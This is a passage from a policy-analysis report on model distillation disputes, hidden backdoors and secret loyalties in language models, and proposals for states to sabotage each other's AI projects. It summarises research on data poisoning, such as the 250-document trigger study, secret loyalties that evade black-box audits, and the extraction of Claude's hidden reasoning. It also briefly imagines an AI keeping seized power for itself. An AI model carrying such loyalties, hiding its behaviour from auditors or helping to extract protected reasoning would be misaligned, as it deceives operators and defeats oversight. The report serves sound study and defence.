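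The accused companies have said little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. In July Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the architecture, not from distillation. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Chinese officials were less dismissive when American officials raised the matter privately at meetings in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments, a US official told Reuters.

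### What the numbers look like from the developer's side

The figures in the June letter work out at about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day over the 45-day campaign, which a student or an office worker could easily reach. Some accounts probably lasted for less time. If a typical one lasted a week, it sent about 165 exchanges a day, which is still plausible for a programmer with an AI coding tool. Anthropic could not have found this campaign by looking for accounts with unusually heavy use.

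The figures Anthropic published in September look quite different. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges in a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds or so, day and night. No person types that much, but an insurer's software might send as many requests when summarising claims letters. So even this volume is suspicious only alongside other signs, such as shared payment methods or thousands of accounts sending variations of one prompt.

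In September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter fell within that period, about 122 million would remain for the eight weeks after 5 June, or 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Either the campaign grew sharply after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

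Moonshot's traffic shows how closely a distillation campaign can resemble ordinary use. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, and the requests came from real people. According to Anthropic, Moonshot showed Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using Kimi, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

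### Is it theft?

Anthropic and OpenAI distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and both accept that the technique is legitimate. No general law forbids it. They object to others using their models' answers without permission to build competing models. That is a breach of contract, but calling it theft requires a further argument, because the developer still has its model and may have been paid for the answers.

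The argument is stronger for some of the conduct. Anthropic says the networks behind these campaigns use stolen credit cards and API keys, which harms people outside the dispute. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' private data to an American company, probably without telling them. Anthropic would struggle to call Claude's answers secret because it sells them openly, but it takes steps to hide the model's reasoning. Tricking Claude into revealing that reasoning therefore comes closer to stealing a trade secret than saving ordinary answers does.

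The evidence for these claims comes largely from the accusers. Anthropic holds the account records and has a commercial interest in limiting cheaper competitors. It also supports export controls on chips, and argued in February that the campaigns strengthened the case for them. The September advisory adds the judgement of agencies with their own sources of intelligence, but they belong to a government in a trade dispute with China. Reuters' review provides more independent evidence. For example, Alibaba researchers described in an April 2025 paper how they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. Such papers confirm that Chinese companies train on answers from American models, but they don't confirm the use of fake accounts or the scale of the campaigns.

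How much the copying helped is also uncertain. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. The number of exchanges isn't a reliable measure of the benefit, because Anthropic found in its own tests that far smaller collections could produce large gains, while a company might also collect millions of answers and learn little from most of them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, acknowledged that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any company's work.

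In November, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed both Z.AI and Moonshot, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.AI's flagship GLM-5.5 was behind schedule partly for this reason. The delays suggest that answers from American models mattered to the companies' progress. But the sources were anonymous, and Z.AI still released a smaller upgrade, GLM-5.4, that month.

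Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offered a way to reconcile the two views in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expected defences against distillation to affect the later training that refines a model between major releases, and limits on computing power to matter more for the initial training of a new flagship. A company that depends on distillation for its updates may still need thousands of chips and skilled engineers to build the original model.

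### Why a useful service is hard to protect

An honest customer and someone copying a model can request exactly the same answers. Suppose the insurer from earlier examples sends 10,000 claims letters to a hosted model and saves the summaries. It could then use the letters and summaries to train a small model to do the same task. The developer cannot tell from the requests whether the insurer will file the summaries or train a model on them.

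A developer doesn't need its own account to copy a model. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells Chinese users access to American models for as much as 70% to 90% below the official price. Its customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Some of the resellers, known as transfer stations, keep prices low by selling records of their customers' conversations to Chinese developers, who use them for distillation. Because the customers' requests are genuine, filters designed to detect artificial prompts may miss them.

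Restricting a model to a few vetted customers seems to help prevent distillation. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, though it found one involving a model of the same class, presumably the public Fable. But the restriction also keeps most people from using the model. One company's defences may also lead copiers to target other companies' models. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that it began distilling Google's and Meta's models as Claude and GPT answers became harder to collect.

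### The defences and their costs

| Defence | What it makes harder | How copiers get around it | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Opening many accounts | Fake documents, or real people paid to pass the check | Delay, less privacy, and no access for people without the right papers |
| Rate limits | Collecting answers quickly | More accounts | Heavy users have to wait or pay more |
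| Hidden reasoning | Training on the model's working | Prompts that trick the model into revealing it | Less chance to check how the model reached an answer |
| Sanctions | Doing business with the companies named | Affiliates, resellers and purchased conversation records | Businesses may have to drop suppliers, customers or products |

Identity checks make each account more expensive to obtain, but grey-market sellers have found ways to pass them. Uren reported that agents travel to low-income countries to recruit people for in-person verification. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited those accounts most. These groups are also among the least able to absorb extra cost and delay.

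A simple calculation shows the limits of rate limits. To collect Q answers in D days under a limit of r requests per account per day, a copier needs

N = Q / (rD)

accounts. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days would take 6,400 accounts at a limit of 100 a day, and 64,000 at a limit of 10. The stricter limit might have hurt, since the largest single network that Anthropic described in February managed just over 20,000 accounts at once. But ten requests a day would make Claude useless to most programmers. And it would barely slow a small project, because a dozen accounts could gather 5,000 answers, as many as the Shanghai researchers used, in six weeks.

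Hiding a model's reasoning withholds the most valuable training material without changing the answer. Anthropic's API returns a "thinking signature" instead of Claude's full reasoning, a reference that lets the system look up the reasoning later in the conversation. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another developer tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

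Anthropic responded in October by stopping users from altering a conversation's history, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). That may inconvenience programmers who edit the history for legitimate reasons. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for a customer such as a hospital to investigate a bad answer.

Developers could catch more networks by sharing information with each other. But their lawyers worry that such sharing between competitors might break antitrust law, and Bloomberg reported in April that it remained limited for this reason. The Law Reform Institute, where the Just Security article's author works, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance that would permit such sharing.

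### Bills without penalties so far

Osmonbekov (2026) noted that existing export controls do not cover large-scale unauthorized distillation. Two bills would give the government a more specific way to respond. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced one of them, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later.

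Under the House bill, the executive branch would have 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from American models and which networks had supplied the accounts. It would publish a list of the attackers. Officials would then vote on whether to add each one to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American technology. The president could also freeze their assets, but would not have to. Just Security defended this discretion, arguing that a threat the president can withdraw gives the companies a reason to stop.

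In August four senators, two from each party, introduced the U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026). According to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026), it also calls for a public list of entities, which would then face export controls from Commerce and financial sanctions from the Treasury. Neither bill appears to have become law. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the House version.

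The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, supports the House bill but objects that it defines extraction too broadly, because the definition relies heavily on violations of a company's terms of service. Developers write those terms, so a company could widen what counts as a national security offence by changing its own contract. A researcher who saved answers to study a model's errors might not know whether that counted as extraction. A definition that also required fraud, or a deliberate effort to get around access controls, would cover the conduct Anthropic described with less risk to ordinary users.

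The administration has so far held back from using its existing powers. In June, Reuters reported that Commerce had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, but the administration dropped the plan to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. By mid-October, the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to Zhou. The November rule on remote access to chips may hurt Moonshot more, because the company rents much of its computing power abroad, but the rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they have distilled anyone's model.

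Sanctions would also affect people who had no part in the copying. American cloud companies would have to screen their customers for links to the listed developers. Freezing the developers' assets could also disrupt payments and licences, and would leave American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models unsure whether they could keep using them.

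## Hidden tampering: backdoors and secret loyalties

A company that builds on someone else's model has to trust that nobody has hidden anything in it. Suppose the insurer from earlier examples runs an open-weight model in its own building, and the model's summaries understate the damage whenever a claims letter mentions a particular law firm. The insurer has full formal control, since it can run, change, monitor and withdraw the model. But the summaries look normal, so it has no reason to intervene, and whoever planted the behaviour controls what the model does with these claims.

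The insurer's model has a backdoor with one trigger and one fixed response, but a secret loyalty can be much more flexible. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, the "principal", without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a foreign state or an executive at the developer. A limit the developer announces, such as Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, is not a secret loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper, places secretly loyal models on two scales: how wide a range of situations triggers the loyalty, and how freely the model chooses what to do. A backdoor is at the narrow end of both. At the other end is a model that constantly looks for chances to help its principal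 and picks its own methods.

Kwon and colleagues also mention a deployed frontier model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. In Forethought's summary, "secret loyalty" means only a loyalty that someone caused on purpose, so this case counts only if someone intended the behavior.

### Who could tamper with a model

| Method | Who is placed to do it | Who could notice |
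|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Anyone whose text the developer collects from the web; contractors who write examples; employees who assemble the data | The developer, if it records and screens the data. Customers rarely see it. |
| Altered weights | An employee or intruder who can change the stored files or a training run; anyone who reposts an open-weight model | The developer or a downloader, by comparing the file with an approved copy |
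| Hidden instructions | Whoever operates the service, including a company that builds a product on the model | Staff who can read the instructions; sometimes users, from odd answers |

Hidden instructions are the quickest form of tampering to add. A hosted model usually receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see, before each conversation. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, by Dave Banerjee of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes poisoning this prompt in its list of ways to create a secretly loyal model. In May 2025 xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Users noticed because Grok raised the topic in unrelated conversations, so a subtler instruction might have lasted longer.

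Altering weights takes more access. A developer can catch a swapped file by comparing its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the whole file, with that of the approved version. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) argues that if a company doesn't reliably prevent such swaps, replacing the deployed model with a disloyal one is probably the easiest attack. Its author suspects that frontier companies don't reliably prevent them now. A fingerprint can't reveal a fault that was in the file when the company approved it.

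Outsiders can still poison a model's training data. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator reportedly put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used to train R1, so users could get around the model's safeguards.

### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published what they called the largest study of poisoning to date. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

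In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to make models write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

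The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how unpredictable the resulting text was. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The team trained 72 models, with three runs of each configuration, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

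The same rule held for other behaviours. The team taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected this attack.

A bigger training set therefore doesn't by itself protect a model, at least up to 13 billion parameters. But writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour anyone could plant. The model only has to link a phrase to noise, whereas a secretly loyal model would have to recognize its principal, work out what would help that person and conceal what it is doing. Anthropic described the tested behaviours as "low-stakes" and said it was unclear whether the result would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It added that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen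 documents into the training data, however many are needed.

Souly and colleagues also left open whether their backdoors would last through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Some backdoors have survived safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this on small models trained to write computer commands. When the poisoned documents stated the link between trigger and behaviour, the backdoor persisted through three stages of clean training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The backdoor was much weaker when the documents only demonstrated the behaviour. The poison was 0.1% of the data, a far larger share than 250 documents in a big training set, so the experiment confirms that such backdoors can last, but not that so few documents can create a lasting one.

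### What it takes to plant a loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports the first direct test of a simple secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three open-weight Qwen models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. The models were meant to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, and to behave like ordinary assistants otherwise.

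The training file contained 60,237 invented conversations. Some showed the loyal behaviour, and others showed the model refusing when the user lacked the extreme views or when the views would have helped a different politician. After training, all three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the trigger.

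For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained one of the models to repeat a fixed sentence after a fixed trigger. This worked every time after 896 examples, while the loyalty took about 67 times as much data and was less reliable. A comment on *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* also suggests that a goal-directed loyalty may need substantially more data than a simple trigger. Part of the extra data made the loyalty more precise. Without the examples of refusal, a model showed the loyalty in 22% of conversations that lacked the condition and for the wrong politician in 19%. The loyalty was narrow and the models were fairly small. Training a model to serve someone flexibly across every kind of work could take more data, though more capable models might need less.

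The attacker also has to time the tampering. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of a year-long training run in which someone inserts a loyalty in the ninth month. The remaining three months of legitimate training could wear it away, so the attacker would also have to make the model resist correction. Inserting the loyalty at the end of training avoids this, but developers keep updating models after release, and those updates could wear it away too.

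### Finding what someone has hidden

Forethought guessed in a January 2026 research note that auditors who could only question a model would probably catch a secret loyalty. But in May, Lamerton and Roger tried five methods of detecting one, including asking the model directly and writing the start of a confession for it to finish. When the auditors didn't know whom the model favoured, every method failed on every model, even if they knew what kind of user triggered the loyalty. An automated auditing agent did no better.

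Direct questions that named the right politician exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers from the three main models. Lamerton and Roger call the detection rate low, but an auditor can ask many questions. If each answer has a 10% chance of exposing the loyalty, 30 independent answers have a 96% chance of exposing it at least once. The untampered models produced no confirmed cases. But the result may be fragile. When the researchers diluted the poisoned examples with ordinary conversations, direct questions exposed the loyalty in about 3% of answers from two models and none from a third.

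Checking the training data worked better. A small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated 100 random conversations from each training file for how worrying they looked. In the most diluted file, where about 3% of conversations were poisoned, one of the three it rated most worrying was poisoned, which would be enough to start an investigation. But a sample of 100 would almost certainly miss the 250-document attack. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training set held about 155 million documents, and the chance of drawing even one poisoned document would be about 1 in 6,000. The developer would have to screen all the data. Gibberish is easy to filter, but other researchers have found ways to pass on a trait through innocent-looking data.

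Auditors with access to a model's internals have more options. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI* reports that when researchers planted a hidden goal in a model, auditors found it only if they had the weights and the training data. A team that could only query the model failed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to make a model reveal poisoned examples it has memorized. It reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in five. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, as the trigger for a secret loyalty would.

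A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In controlled tests, probes could distinguish a model about to misbehave from one behaving normally more than 99% of the time, without anyone knowing the trigger. An operator could therefore stop a bad action without finding the trigger first. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that searches for the trigger itself. In a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment", the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as most suspicious, although none of them set off the backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) makes an even more optimistic claim in its title about backdoors added by fine-tuning. However, cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model, a trainer could plant a backdoor that no practical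 test would find.

All of this assumes that the checkers are honest and their tools work. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* points out that an attacker with access to the training system could compromise the monitor too. The lack of a confirmed case also doesn't prove much because, as Banerjee notes, nobody hears about the most successful sabotage.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

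People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this check by doing those people's jobs. A single person or a very small group might then be able to take over even an established democracy.

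A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, perhaps presenting this as modernization. The leaders of a developer could instead sell an army autonomous weapons with secret loyalties, which pass the army's security tests and later turn on the government.

A small group could also keep the strongest capabilities for itself without tampering with a model. A developer's leaders can use a new model before the public knows it exists, possibly without the safeguards applied to customers. If that model is far better than any other at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons, they could use it to gain money and influence until nobody could stop them. If it can also do AI research, it might help them build a better model before rivals catch up. Outsiders may not know what a developer has. This was the case with Mythos before an accidental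 leak in March 2026, though nothing suggests a plot there.

These routes depend on AI that can replace most of the people a coup needs, and today's models cannot command an army or run a ministry alone. Forethought, where Davidson works, argues that data poisoning becomes dangerous once AI matches human experts at AI research, because a model with a secret loyalty could then pass it on to its successors. Someone who thinks that stage is decades away has less reason to worry now. But if a government automates its forces gradually, there may never be an obvious time to ask whom the systems obey.

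Rival developers are another obstacle to a plotter. Banerjee expects that one principal would struggle to infiltrate every leading company, so a government could have models from several developers check each other's work. He adds that defenders could try the attack themselves to learn what traces it leaves, and could watch what employees ask the company's AI researchers to do. Still, he thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull well ahead, which would leave no equal model to check its work.

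A reader replying to *AI-Enabled Coups* raised a different problem, which is that anyone who seizes power this way must trust the AI they use to do it. With few humans left to supervise it, a system whose goals differ from the plotter's could keep power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but an overconfident one would put everybody else in greater danger.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers make and enforce rules against using AI for coups, audit models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

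Internal rules are hard to rely on because the people they are meant to stop may be in charge of enforcing them. A chief executive who can order staff to build a secret loyalty into a model can probably also order an employee to skip the audit. The rules would need to be backed by records that no one person can erase and by outside auditors with access to the weights and training data.

Sharing the strongest systems conflicts with the case for keeping them secret, because each extra copy of the weights could be leaked or stolen. Hosted access avoids that risk and lets a legislature or court use the same model as the company, but the company's leaders could switch it off just when it was needed. An independent host, legally required to keep the service running, would be safer against a coup, but it would also give thieves another organization to target.

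### Can a thief trust a stolen model?

Hidden tampering also affects a state that steals a model. The thief has the weights, so it can use the scanners and probes that require them. But it probably lacks the training data, which helped auditors find the planted goal, and it can't ask the developer's staff what they did.

Testing costs much less than training. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals for American models, or 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if every insider with access to the training systems is included. The costs in the table are based on RAND's 2024 estimate that running a model costs half a cent per thousand tokens, and on assumed lengths of 1,000 tokens per answer and 100,000 per automated audit.

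| Option | Scale | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask 30 direct questions about each of 2,000 people | 60 million tokens | $300 |
| Run 20 automated audits for each of 2,000 people in 50 situations | 200 billion tokens | $1 million |
| Train a leading model | A full training run | Hundreds of millions of dollars |

Lamerton and Roger consider it prohibitively expensive to search every combination of principal and situation. It would be for an academic team, but the computing cost is small for a state that would otherwise pay for a training run. Experts would also have to review the suspicious answers, because ordinary models sometimes produce answers that look loyal to a principal.

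The thief would find it harder to be confident that the model has no planted fault. If it initially puts the chance of one at 10%, and its tests would find 88% of such faults and raise no false alarms, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.3%. If the tests would find only 20%, the chance falls to about 8%. The 88% figure is close to the scanner's success rate with simple backdoors, but the thief has no good way to estimate the rate for a loyalty of unknown design. Testing also takes time, and two months of it would use up a third of a six-month lead.

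How much this matters depends on what the thief wants to do. It can run a stolen model on isolated computers to look for flaws in foreign software, then try each exploit on its own test machines, where a wrong answer only wastes some time. Letting the model write code for missile systems, manage government networks or train the next generation of models is much riskier, because a hidden fault could spread before anyone noticed its effects. A cautious state could therefore keep the stolen model away from its own systems but use it almost immediately for hacking, which is probably the use it wants most.

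Even a state that trained its own model would have reason to suspect tampering. It would still collect text from a web that others can poison, and its own engineers could plant a loyalty to a faction or a foreign government. But it would at least have the training data and could record who changed what.

### Planting faults to deter theft

If distrust makes a stolen model less useful, a developer might try to create that distrust deliberately. American officials did something similar during the Cold War. In the early 1980s they learned what technology Soviet agents were trying to obtain and arranged for them to get defective versions. Gus Weiss, a White House official who proposed the scheme, later wrote that faulty chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline. The Soviet Union then had reason to doubt other technology it had stolen.

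Those officials could send the bad parts to the thief and the good ones to customers, but a developer usually has one set of weights for everybody. The developer could train the model to work properly only when its servers add a secret password to each request, so that a thief without it would get a poor model. But the thief can fine-tune the weights, and a modest number of good examples might restore the missing ability. The thief could also buy hosted access and compare the genuine model's answers with those of the stolen copy.

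The developer could instead plant a backdoor that responds to signs of the thief, such as questions in Chinese about Chinese military equipment. But honest customers, including Taiwanese analysts, ask such questions too. A backdoor can also activate without its trigger. The poisoned models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* produced the harmful command in up to 0.06% of responses to certain prompts that lacked the trigger. At that rate, a service with 10 million requests a day could spoil 6,000 of them. Someone who bought the trigger from an employee, or a hacker who worked it out, could also use it against every customer.

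A secret fault may punish a thief, but it can't deter theft unless potential thieves know that the developer's models might contain one. If the developer let them know, its customers would hear too, and a hospital couldn't verify the promise that only thieves were at risk. The Pentagon feared hidden limits in Claude, though the government's record contained no example of one, and hidden faults would give that fear a factual basis. Even a bluff would damage customers' trust, because neither they nor the thief could disprove it.

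A decoy would be fairer to customers. The developer could leave a deliberately flawed model on its network where only an intruder would look, and never use it to serve anyone. Announcing that decoys exist would make a thief doubt whether the stolen model was real, without casting doubt on the product. But the thief could compare the decoy's answers with those of the hosted service. To be convincing, the decoy would have to match the real model on most questions, so the thief would still get a fairly good model.

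## Sabotage between states: the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a situation they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argued that major powers would try to sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival came close to building superintelligence, which they defined as AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. They also argued that a government that expected sabotage might decide not to try to build superintelligence.

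The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch a nuclear attack because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, by contrast, a state would act before its rival succeeded. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

They argue that if only one state had superintelligence, it might design weapons that nobody else could match, and perhaps disable its rivals' nuclear forces. An American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. Rivals and allies would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to either outcome is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. A lead of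 a few months could then become very large.

The idea of attacking data centres predates MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refers to a 2023 TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute. He wanted countries to agree to halt frontier AI development and to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. MAIM can begin without a treaty because it relies on each state's fear of the others.

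### From spying to missiles

A state would first spy on its rival's AI project to learn how far it had got. It could then sabotage the project secretly, for instance by poisoning the training data or interfering with a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the project's computers over the internet, then strike the data centres with drones or missiles. As a last step, it could attack targets that have nothing to do with AI. Escalating gradually gives the rival several chances to back down.

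Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did not expect mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to stay stable by itself. They wanted governments to tell each other which projects they would attack, and to distinguish those projects from data centres that serve ordinary customers. Governments would also build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would avoid fortifying their projects in ways that rivals might take as a bid for dominance. Later, they could let each other check where chips are and inspect data centres with the help of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

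Wildeford and Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it was unclear whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. The difference matters because states might well sabotage each other's projects without making anyone safer.

### When a state would attack

A simple model helps to test the proposal. Let p be the chance that an attack stops the rival's project, L the loss the attacker expects if the rival succeeds, and C the cost of attacking, including retaliation. The attack is worthwhile if

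p × L > C

Suppose L is 100 and C is 30. These numbers, like the others in this section's calculations, are illustrative. If p is 0.5, the attack prevents an expected loss of 50, which is more than C, so the state attacks. If p is 0.2, the attack prevents an expected loss of 20, which is less than C, so the state holds back. The state breaks even when p equals C divided by L, or 0.3.

A state can also choose among several kinds of attack, and the ones most likely to work usually cost the most:

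| Attack | p | C | Expected benefit minus cost, if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sabotage of a training run | 0.1 | 3 | 7 |
| Open cyberattack on data centres | 0.3 | 20 | 10 |
| Missile strikes on data centres | 0.6 | 80 | −20 |

With these numbers, the state would choose the cyberattack. If the developer improved its defences and cut the attack's chance of success to 0.2, the state would switch to secret sabotage. It would not fire missiles in either case, although they are the most likely to work.

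The MIRI critique reports that in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. Its author had not yet seen sabotage stop AI development in a game, even when players used missiles. The critique acknowledges that the sample is small. Players also do not face real retaliation.

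Retaliation could make C very large. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of such a strike. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings to show that a threat can work without a precise threshold, since nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. But if vague nuclear threats stop rivals from attacking American infrastructure, they may also stop rivals from attacking American data centres, which counts against the proposal.

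### When the threat would deter

A believable threat may still fail to deter. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it may decide to continue and risk sabotage.

Suppose that superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state and that the project costs 20, whether or not it succeeds. If a rival's attack has a chance p of stopping the project, the state's expected gain from trying is

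100 × (1 − p) − 20

This is positive when p is below 0.8. In the earlier example, the rival attacks whenever p is above 0.3, so between 0.3 and 0.8 one state builds and the other attacks. In that range, the threat produces a conflict instead of preventing one.

The rival could try to change this by threatening further damage. If its attack also destroyed 60 worth of ports and power stations, the state would go ahead only if p were below 0.2. But attacking ports would provoke far more retaliation than attacking one project. If this retaliation raised C from 30 to 80, the rival would attack only if p were above 0.8, and the state might not believe the threat.

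MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes it painful even if it succeeds. According to MIRI's analysis, sabotage probably can't do much more than delay an AI project, because developers watch training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. If sabotage can only delay a project, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

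Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. To protect its project, the state would have to spend money and time that could have gone into research. If it also refused inspections and kept going after limited sabotage, other states would learn how aggressive it was and could justify stronger measures. Delay is valuable, especially if rivals use the time to catch up or negotiate. But the stronger measures are also the most dangerous, so the risk that critics at RAND and MIRI worry about remains.

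### Seeing how close a rival is

In the model so far, the attacker knows what it is attacking. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments may not know. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published his reply.) Spies and satellites can track chips and data centres, but a better algorithm is harder to detect. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because DeepSeek had used much less computing infrastructure than American developers did for their leading models. American analysts could also make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and concluding that it was about to build superintelligence.

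To include this uncertainty, let q be the attacker's estimate of the chance that the project really threatens it. The state now attacks if

p × q × L > C

With p at 0.5, L at 100 and C at 30, the state attacks if q is above 0.6. Even if its estimates are accurate, up to 40% of its attacks would hit a harmless project. If its leaders think a rival's dominance would be ten times as bad, L is 1,000 and the state attacks if q is above 0.06. About 94% of attacks made right at that threshold would be mistakes. Hendrycks and his co-authors stress how terrible dominance would be to show that states would act, but the same fear would make states act on very weak evidence.

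Each side might also fear that the other was about to attack, and decide to attack first. Spying could make this worse, because a government can use the same access to check a rival's progress and to steal its methods. A developer that discovers an intruder won't know which the intruder came to do.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM causes the danger, but it doesn't show that governments could see their rivals' progress well enough to make MAIM work.

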